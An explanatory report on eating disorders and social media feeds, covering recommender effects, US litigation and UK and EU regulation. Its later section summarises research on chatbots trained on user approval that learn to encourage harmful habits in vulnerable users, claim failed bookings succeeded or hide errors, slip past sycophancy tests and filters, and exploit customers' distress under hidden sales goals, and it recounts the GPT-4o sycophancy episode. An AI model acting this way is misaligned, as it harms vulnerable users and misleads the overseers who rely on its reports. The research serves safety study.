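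Inserting recovery videos into the feeds of people with eating disorders could cause the recommender to show them more videos about eating disorders in general. On TikTok, recovery and pro-eating-disorder videos already tend to reach the same people. A platform could reduce this risk by excluding reactions to the inserted videos from its training data, and it should keep checking people's feeds after it stops inserting them.

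### What people with eating disorders ask for

Participants in Shrestha and colleagues' focus groups wanted platforms to remove harmful posts before they appeared. One said that trigger warnings and blurred posts "don't do anything". Another described a "constant everyday battle with your algorithm", and some had left social media to protect their recovery. Participants also wanted to personalise the protection, because different posts upset different people. One suggested an AI tool that would ask users after a video whether it contained anything they wanted hidden in future.

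Shrestha and colleagues propose a feed reset that people could use after a diagnosis or during a relapse, instead of giving up social media altogether. All 18 participants had a history of eating disorders, but the researchers excluded anyone who was currently ill. Someone who is ill might refuse a filter that they would welcome a year later.

A filter can also run on a person's own device. Choi and colleagues cite research on a tool that censors images of food, which found that preventing people from viewing food content unthinkingly could help them manage an eating disorder in daily life. This is among the little evidence here that comes from the people a filter is meant to protect. But a filter that hid all food content would also remove the food videos that some of Choi and colleagues' participants found helpful. They suggest tools that help people decide before they watch and that soften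 the effects afterwards.

A filter on the user's device may hide videos without changing how the platform recommends them. If the filter covers a video but doesn't skip it, the platform may still count that time as viewing and recommend more similar videos.

Ladwig and colleagues' trial trained people to use social media differently, which needs no cooperation from platforms. Griffiths and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask whether a patient's TikTok feed is interfering with treatment and explain how watch time shapes the feed. Kruger and colleagues want researchers to try delivering brief support on TikTok itself, since many people with eating disorders can't get treatment.

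These measures are inexpensive and could help people now. But they rely on someone who is ill to notice which videos are harmful, stop watching them and keep correcting the feed, even though difficulty looking away is part of the problem. A default limit set by the platform doesn't depend on whether the person is well enough to do this on a given day.

### The cost of blocking too much

Any filter strong enough to catch most harmful posts will also catch some helpful ones. Kruger and colleagues describe a study by Lookingbill and colleagues of 200 TikTok videos from ten hashtags related to eating disorders. Of these, 62% supported recovery, 29.5% promoted eating disorders and 8.5% opposed them. Blocking all ten hashtags would have hidden the 59 harmful videos along with the 141 others.

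A better filter would still wrongly remove many recovery videos, because people with eating disorders see so much recovery content. In Griffiths and colleagues' TikTok study, the average participant received 39 pro-eating-disorder videos and 139 recovery videos in a month. A filter that removed 80% of the pro-eating-disorder videos and 20% of the recovery videos would remove about 31 harmful videos and 28 recovery videos from that person's feed.

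Some of those 28 would not be a real loss, since many recovery videos have harmful elements. Exempting everything with a recovery tag would also be a mistake. Another study in Kruger and colleagues' review examined 1,074 posts tagged as binge eating recovery, and 177 of them concerned restrictive diets.

Some people would also lose more than others from a crude filter that hid every post about bodies or eating disorders. In Shrestha and colleagues' focus groups, a man and a person of colour said they had rarely seen anyone like themselves in material about eating disorders or recovery, and that this had left them feeling ashamed or alienated. Such a filter would make posts showing people like them even harder to find.

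The right balance depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. Deleting a recovery video takes it away from everyone and may hurt the person who made it. Lowering its recommendation score means fewer people come across it, but the maker's followers and people who search for it can still watch it. A platform can therefore accept more mistakes when it limits recommendations than when it deletes posts. It could cap dieting and body-focused videos by default and let each person choose how much recovery content to see.

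## What have courts and regulators required of platforms?

In the United States, juries have ordered Meta and Google to pay damages over harm to young users, and Meta has settled with most states by agreeing to limit teenagers' time on its apps. British and EU law go further by regulating recommendation systems themselves. But almost none of these measures require a platform to show that vulnerable users now see less harmful material.

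### Is a feed speech or a product?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. A person harmed by a dieting video therefore can't usually sue the platform for hosting it. To get around this, plaintiffs argue that the platform is a product with a defective design.

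The argument works well for some features. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. Snap could have removed it without moderating anyone's posts. A company can also change autoplay, infinite scroll or late-night notifications without looking at what posts contain.

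A feed full of dieting videos is harder to classify, because the company built the recommender but other people made the videos. In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 bars a claim if the alleged duty would require the company to monitor other people's content. It would probably bar a claim that the company had a duty to recommend fewer body-focused posts, since the company would have to identify them. It might not bar a claim that the company had a duty to stop ranking posts by watch time.

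Appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms from claims over their recommendations. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* that Section 230 barred a claim that Meta had designed Facebook to encourage posts inciting violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. That claim resembles the complaint that Instagram steers dieting posts to people with eating disorders. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. TikTok had allegedly recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it.

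If recommendations are a company's own speech, the company can invoke the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they curate feeds according to their own content standards. It left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior, so First Amendment protection may be weakest for feeds driven purely by engagement.

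### The appeals ruling of August 2026

Meta and TikTok hoped the Ninth Circuit would decide before any federal trial whether Section 230 covers claims about design. On 10 August 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, three judges dismissed their appeals without deciding that question.

A company can normally appeal only after a final judgment, but it can appeal earlier to protect a right not to face trial at all, because the trial itself would destroy that right. Meta argued that Section 230 confers such a right. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that it provides only a defence to liability, which a company can still raise on appeal if it loses at trial. She wrote that Congress is explicit when it wants to give someone immunity from being sued.

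The companies therefore keep their main defence. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims about platform features. She expressed scepticism about claims that the companies failed to warn users, but let those claims proceed "for now".

Reports differ on how many lawsuits the ruling affected. *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (Mion, 2026) gives a figure of more than 3,000. *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, gives about 2,400 in federal court and about 3,300 more in a California state proceeding that was not part of the appeal.

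### Verdicts and settlements

Juries returned three notable verdicts against platforms in 2026. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes the last, which had little to do with feeds or teenagers.

| Case | Who won | Grounds | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March | A 20-year-old woman, against Meta and Google | Negligent design of Instagram and YouTube, to which she said she became addicted as a child | $6 million |
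| New Mexico, March | The state, against Meta | Misleading users about safety and enabling child sexual exploitation | $375 million |
| New Mexico, penalty in October | Meta lost | Misleading Facebook users about data privacy and the handling of hate speech | $25 billion |

Meta and Google said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta said it would also appeal in both New Mexico cases. The Los Angeles judge has refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In August, the judge in New Mexico's child safety case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

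A second Los Angeles trial would have dealt with eating disorders more directly. Two teenagers, 16-year-old S.J. from Illinois and 18-year-old K.D.B. from Mississippi, said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine. They blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use, and said the platforms had caused depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, two days after jury selection began.

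That left Snap, which settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that lawyers were still choosing a jury at the time, so no jury weighed the evidence. A settlement compensates the plaintiff but doesn't establish that the platform caused the illness, and it gives other courts no ruling to follow.

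Other cases have also ended in settlements. The first school district selected for trial settled with all the companies, and the next school-district trials are not due until February 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). Tennessee, which had built its case around Meta's internal documents, settled partway through its trial (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*).

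### How the companies dispute causation

The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. When Meta challenged the Los Angeles verdict, it argued that social media addiction isn't recognised in the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, the standard American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, according to Hutchinson's *Meta faces a raft of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). A Meta safety executive told the Tennessee jury that she couldn't "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*.

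The argument about the manual doesn't work against a claim about an eating disorder, which the manual does recognise, but it is hard to prove that the feed caused the disorder. Suppose 2% of young women who see little pro-eating-disorder content develop a disorder, compared with 3% of those who see a lot, and the content accounts for the difference. Two of every three cases in the second group would have occurred anyway, so the chance that the content caused any one woman's illness is one in three. A civil plaintiff generally has to show that the content more likely than not caused her illness, and on statistics alone that would require it to more than double the risk.

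A plaintiff can also use evidence about her own life, such as records showing that her feed changed before her symptoms began. She doesn't have to prove that the feed was the only cause. She can also claim that it worsened an illness she already had, and the clinical evidence for that is somewhat better than the evidence that feeds cause the illness.

Under a long-standing rule of American negligence law, a defendant who carelessly injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the full injury, even if most people would not have been hurt. A company therefore can't defend itself by showing that the injured user was unusually vulnerable or that its average user is fine.

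States can avoid much of this problem by suing for deception. New Mexico had to prove that Meta misled people about safety, not that Instagram made a particular child ill. But a company can stop deceiving people by changing what it tells them, without changing its recommender.

### What Meta agreed to change

Meta agreed to the largest settlement on 26 August, during the trial of a federal case brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. It will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, and Texas more than $1 billion under a separate agreement, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Florida refused to join and is still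 suing, Orlando Weekly reported.

By default, users under 18 will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists several other terms:

- Meta must hide like counts from teenagers and ban filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.
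- Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised.
- Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
- Meta must maintain, review and improve its existing content protections for teenagers.

PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* adds that the content controls cover harmful material about eating disorders.

The time limit will reduce the amount of body-focused content that heavy users see but not its share of their feeds. In Meta's own study, such posts made up 10.5% of what the unhappier teenagers saw. For a teenager with that feed who viewed two posts a minute for three hours a day, a two-hour limit would cut the number of these posts from about 38 a day to about 25. Someone who already spent less than two hours a day would see as many as before.

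The non-personalised feed would do more to change what teenagers see, but they have to choose it, and few people change optional settings. Faster responses to reports will help teenagers who recognise a post as harmful, but not those who want to keep watching. Meta has to respond to the reports but doesn't necessarily have to remove the posts.

Under Meta's teen social media settlement, an independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, systems and raw data. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told them that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place.

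Meta will give a new research foundation data from users who consent, according to CyberInsider. Outside researchers may learn more from the foundation, and if it also surveys those users, it could repeat Meta's comparison of vulnerable teenagers with other teenagers.

About $5 billion of the payment depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its overnight block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Without such a condition, teenagers who reached their limit on Instagram could move to TikTok, as members of Reddit's banned forums moved to other sites.

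### Britain's duty to keep content from children

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 puts content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an eating disorder or behaviours associated with one in the most serious category of legal content harmful to children, alongside pornography and the promotion of suicide. Platforms that allow such content and that children are likely to use must run proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it. This duty doesn't depend on anyone proving an injury in court.

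The Act also requires platforms to assess the risk to children, including how their algorithms spread harmful content and whether some kinds of content particularly affect certain groups. Under the Act, harm can come from encountering the same kind of content repeatedly. In principle, a company should consider what a hundred dieting videos might do to a child with an eating disorder, even if one would be harmless.

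Ofcom, the regulator, sets out measures in codes that took effect in July 2025. Platforms at medium or high risk of carrying the most serious category of content must keep posts likely to belong to it out of children's recommendations. They should also reduce the prominence of some less serious material, including posts that shame people for their body type. The codes call for effective age checks so that platforms know which users are children.

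The Act's main gap is ordinary dieting and fitness content. A video that promotes extreme restriction may fall under the Act's definition, but a workout routine or a record of someone's meals usually won't. Ofcom must treat a company that follows the relevant code as having met its duty. A platform could therefore filter the content its software detects as promoting eating disorders, comply with the code, and still send vulnerable teenagers several times as much body-focused content as it sends everyone else.

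The Act's protections also weaken at 18, though about one in five people aged 16 to 24 in England screen positive for a possible eating disorder. For adults using the largest services, the Act provides for optional tools that reduce exposure to content promoting eating disorders. Someone who is ill has to choose to use such a tool and keep it switched on.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its early fines went mostly to pornography companies and small websites. In December 2025, it fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million over inadequate age checks. Such cases are easier to prove than a fault in a recommender, because an investigator can see from outside whether a site checks ages.

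### The EU's duty to assess risk

The EU's Digital Services Act covers adults as well as children. Every year, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They have to consider how their recommenders contribute, take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks, and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

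The Act doesn't mention eating disorders in its list of risks or say how much harm is acceptable. This makes it broader than the British codes, since a company can't ignore dieting videos just because they break no rule. But it also leaves the company to judge first which risks matter and whether its remedies are adequate, so a platform that assessed only average wellbeing could overlook the people most affected.

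Researchers with access to platforms' data could expose that kind of omission. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data to study systemic risks, although platforms can object on grounds such as security or trade secrets. A team could request data on how the share of body-focused posts varies between feeds, then survey consenting users to find out who receives the most. Until now, outsiders have had to rely on small groups of volunteers.

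In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain even public data. In February 2026, it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features might harm users, including children and vulnerable adults, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the finding. A preliminary finding doesn't oblige a company to change anything, but the company may offer binding commitments to avoid a fine.

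The February finding is the closest any of these authorities has come to treating the recommender itself as the problem. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to change its basic design, including its recommender. But the finding concerned compulsive use, and TikTok could make its app less compulsive for everyone while still showing people with eating disorders a very different mix of videos than it shows other users.

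### What a rule about results would require

A regulator could instead set a target for the feeds of vulnerable users. It might require Instagram to repeat its survey of teenagers every year, with an auditor choosing the sample and classifying the posts. The target might be for body-focused content to make up less than 5% of what the unhappier group sees. Meta could choose how to meet the target, and the auditor could check the result without diagnosing anyone.

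Any target for exposure to harmful posts would be partly arbitrary, because nobody knows what level is safe. A company under pressure to meet the target might also hide recovery posts, so the auditor would have to count how many of those were hidden. In the United States, a target defined by the subject of posts would also invite challenges under Section 230 and the First Amendment.

A rule that required companies to measure and publish the gap, but not to close it, would avoid most of these difficulties. Parents, researchers and courts could still see whether the gap was shrinking. A company that published a threefold gap every year would also find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen harm to the teenagers who fared worse.

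## Does training a chatbot on user approval teach it to target vulnerable users?

Researchers found that chatbots trained on the approval of simulated users learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who would reward it, while giving everyone else sensible advice. No one has demonstrated anything comparable in a commercial product, but user feedback probably helped make ChatGPT more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear, in April 2025.

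### How approval enters training

A chatbot begins as a model trained to predict text. Developers then refine it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the standard version, paid annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model to predict which responses people would prefer. This second model, called a preference model or reward model, can score millions of responses without anyone reading them.

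Users can supply the feedback instead, by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, or by coming back the next day. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on user feedback, and cites recommender systems as the inspiration. The researchers used a million examples to train a model to predict the probability that a user would put a heart on a response, which users can do when they like it. This prediction was one of three rewards used to train the chatbot. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and the predicted heart 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

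The predicted heart serves the same purpose here as the predicted long watch in a feed's scoring formula. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were the best predictor of retention, defined as whether a new user was still active in the second week. Users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the responses on the first day had 8% higher odds of staying. Unlike watch time, a heart is a deliberate signal. But a chatbot can write whatever gets the reaction, while a recommender can only choose among existing posts.

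In a live test, the version with the highest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also fell. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Users often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, so the model began saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

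About one response in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. A small and unusual set of reactions therefore shaped the chatbot for everyone. Han and colleagues didn't report results for vulnerable users, so their test can't show whether the chatbot treated those users differently.

### Why approval can reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealized version of the training, each possible response becomes more or less likely according to its reward r:

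new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β measures how strongly the training favours responses with higher rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time. If agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting the user earns 0, the trained model will agree 40% of the time when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. If the rewards are swapped, agreement falls to 8% when β is 1. So the training makes whatever the raters favour more common, and it reduces sycophancy if they favour being corrected.

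Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as users do when they give a thumbs up or down, because that person may share the mistake. Nobody has yet tested this conjecture.

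Targeting vulnerable users is different from being sycophantic towards everyone. Training on user approval favors targeting only if users differ in what they approve of and the model can tell from the conversation which kind of user is present. A model then gets the highest average reward by encouraging the people who want encouragement and cautioning the people who want caution. A single model can do both because its response depends on what the user has said.

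### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would discover this strategy without anyone intending it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They then trained it in four settings:

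| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
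| Political questions | Asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model responded to a batch of 160 opening situations, which another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written in advance.
2. A third AI model played the user and rated the conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, which gave them ten of each.
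4. They trained the model to make responses like the first ten more likely and responses like the second ten less likely, then started again with the updated model.

At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could get positive feedback from them through harmful behaviour. This behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, the trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to steal medication and sell it to pay for gambling.

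It's unrealistic to assume everyone would reward this, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others. Claude wrote a short profile of each user for the chatbot to read. The gameable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others' implied that they were independent and made their own decisions. The model playing the user gave high ratings for encouragement only if the user was gameable.

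Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful habits, while responding appropriately to the rest. With two almost identical user profiles, changing the character traits was enough to change the model's advice.

How the researchers picked training examples may help explain how so few users could have such an effect. In a batch of 160 conversations, about three would involve gameable users. If all three got top ratings, they would make up nearly a third of the ten positive examples. Real feedback could be similarly lopsided if the people who rate a chatbot are the ones with the strongest reactions.

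### Did the profiles make it too easy?

Telling a chatbot that a user is gullible makes that user easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues also tried subtler cues, this time with half of the users gameable. The model learned to target gameable users even faster without profiles when their messages made it fairly clear that they were gameable. When the two groups' messages were hard to tell apart, the model struggled to target the gameable users after one message but managed to after two.

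In another version, the only difference between users was that the gameable ones liked red and the others liked blue. The model still learned to target the gameable users, and did so faster than when their profiles implied gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may have made the model more careful at first.

They also gave both groups identical opening messages, so that only the rest of the conversation could distinguish them. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. So when a user's group was unclear, the model also behaved harmfully toward some users who weren't gameable.

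The colour experiment is the most informative of these because a favourite colour has nothing to do with vulnerability. The model needed only a cue that predicted approval, much as a recommender can single out people with eating disorders without any concept of the illness. But these versions don't show that subtle cues would be enough if only 2% of users were gameable, since the model would then have far fewer examples to learn from.

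### Why tests and safeguards missed it

Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on their trained models. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. The sycophancy tests used quiz questions and requests for feedback on things like poems and arguments, and the toxicity test used sentences for the model to complete. None of the tests included a dependent person looking for permission to do something harmful.

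An average across users would have included the 2%, but these tests left them out. A developer would be more likely to find the harmful responses by checking real conversations. If the model responded harmfully to 2% of users, a random sample of 200 conversations would contain about four harmful responses, although a reviewer would still have to recognize them.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

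The second attempted fix was to have another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped but didn't solve the problem. In the therapy setting, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped pretending that failed bookings had succeeded but began discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would eventually discover a false booking but might never suspect that the question about the weather was a way to hide an error.

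Judge models are much better now than GPT-4o-mini was, so filtering would probably catch more. But reading a model's written reasoning might not add much. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Does the result hold up?

The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some settings were artificial. The booking tool always failed, for instance, and users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The models were also small, although the same harmful behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

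In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested 11 models, including the original Llama model, in three of the same settings, using a different training method. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users after training. Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting but more in the action advice and political settings.

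Part of the explanation was that, in the therapy setting, the model was told it was a therapist and given an explicit description of the user's vulnerability. This seemed to make larger models more cautious. But they were also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone, which is a concern for people who hint at a problem without naming it.

Eshuijs and colleagues are more optimistic about safety training than Williams and colleagues. In the therapy setting, two models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as those two did little or no harm. Different training methods may explain some of the disagreement. Williams and colleagues picked the most extreme conversations from a large batch, so a rare harmful response could strongly influence training. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several responses to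 the same message, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to say.

They also found that most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful, and neither did the models' behaviour before training. But half of their users were gameable, and an AI model again played the users, so we can't tell from this study whether the 2% result would hold elsewhere.

More realistic simulated users might make a repeat of the experiment more convincing. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, built simulated users from 516 psychotherapy cases and report that long conversations with vulnerable ones exposed safety failures in AI systems. Researchers would still have to decide what the simulated users reward.

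### What real users approve of

The best evidence from real users comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched a sample of 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming the user's belief that others are persecuting them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

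The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This supports the simulations' premise that some people approve of responses that may harm them.

The ratings also depended on whether people noticed the harm. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as sending a message the chatbot had written and regretting it, gave fewer thumbs up than average. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave more than average. Developers can therefore use low ratings to find harm that users recognize, but training a chatbot on ratings may reward harmful responses when users don't notice the harm.

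Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Choosing the responses it scored highest barely changed how often they were potentially disempowering. This suggests that a reward built for goals other than user approval can avoid most of the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though this one didn't discourage disempowering responses. The test used 360 artificial conversations and didn't compare vulnerable users with others.

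### The GPT-4o update

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, it learned how misleading user approval can be. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes involving memory and fresher data.

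The update did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the testers' unease.

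The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

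OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift worse. In its first statement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Memory gives a chatbot the same kind of information about a user as the profiles did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

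The episode is good evidence that training on user approval can make a major product more sycophantic, and that favourable average results can hide the problem. It isn't evidence of targeting, because OpenAI described a change in how the model treated users in general and didn't publish separate results for vulnerable people.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new tests should make a repeat less likely, but Williams and colleagues' results suggest that general sycophancy tests could miss a model that is sycophantic towards only a few people.

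### Are chatbots really trained for engagement?

A reasonable objection is that the leading assistants aren't trained mainly to please users or keep them talking. OpenAI also rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published rules for model behavior. Sharma and colleagues write that developers now often train on synthetic data generated from such written principles, although human feedback still plays a central role. Approval was the only reward in Williams and colleagues' main experiments, so those experiments probably overstate the risk for these products.

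But user approval can influence a chatbot without being its main reward. In the GPT-4o update, it was one signal among several. A company can also favour approval when choosing which version to release, as OpenAI did when it relied on a small group of users' reactions. Meta's researchers recommend using predicted heart reactions to screen new versions, alongside separate checks for safety and accuracy.

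The objection is weaker for companion apps, which offer friendship or romance and depend on people coming back. Williams and colleagues cite an interview with the chief executive of Replika, one such app, as part of their evidence that companies already retrain chatbots on user feedback. Some researchers want language models to get better at predicting engagement in general. *Rushes* (2026), which presents a dataset of choices made by volunteers playing interactive stories, argues that modelling engagement is becoming as important as modelling competence, but acknowledges that the same methods could make products addictive.

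A chatbot that learns each person's preferences could serve people better than one trained on average preferences, but it would also have more information about them to exploit. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that a system that understood someone's emotional vulnerabilities could use them to manipulate that person.

Companies whose chatbots earn money from advertising or sales have a further incentive to target vulnerable users, and they don't need approval-based training to act on it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the model wouldn't otherwise have recommended. Twelve of them used a customer's distress or money worries to promote that option. For example, one model told a customer who was short of money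 to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Without the instruction, it had recommended the refund every time.

The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never pushed the hidden option, so developers can evidently prevent this. But the newest Gemini model relied heavily on users' distress and money worries. Google has begun to test for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends the tests Google published for Gemini 3 Pro and measures whether talking with a model changes what people in the United States, Britain and India believe and do. Tests like these could reveal targeting if researchers included enough vulnerable people and reported the results for that group separately.

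## How do chatbots respond to people with eating disorders?

A chatbot can harm someone with an eating disorder by giving them the same dieting advice it gives everyone else. Recent models usually give more cautious answers when a person says they have an eating disorder, but they often miss the signs when the person doesn't say so. This is a serious weakness because many people with eating disorders hide the illness or don't recognize it.

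### Tessa, Character.AI and the warnings of 2025

In 2023, NEDA shut down Tessa, a chatbot it had offered to people struggling with eating disorders. Winecoff and Klyman (2025) write in *From Symptoms to Systems* that Tessa ran for more than a year and was well reviewed at first, but then began giving weight-loss advice. NEDA closed it after an outcry on social media. According to NEDA, Tessa was supposed to choose from a set of prewritten replies, but the company that supplied the technology had switched to a generative model without NEDA's knowledge.

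*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, notes that an eating disorder chatbot suspended in 2023, evidently Tessa, had been through randomized controlled trials. If those trials tested the chatbot's prewritten replies, they provide no evidence about the model that replaced those replies.

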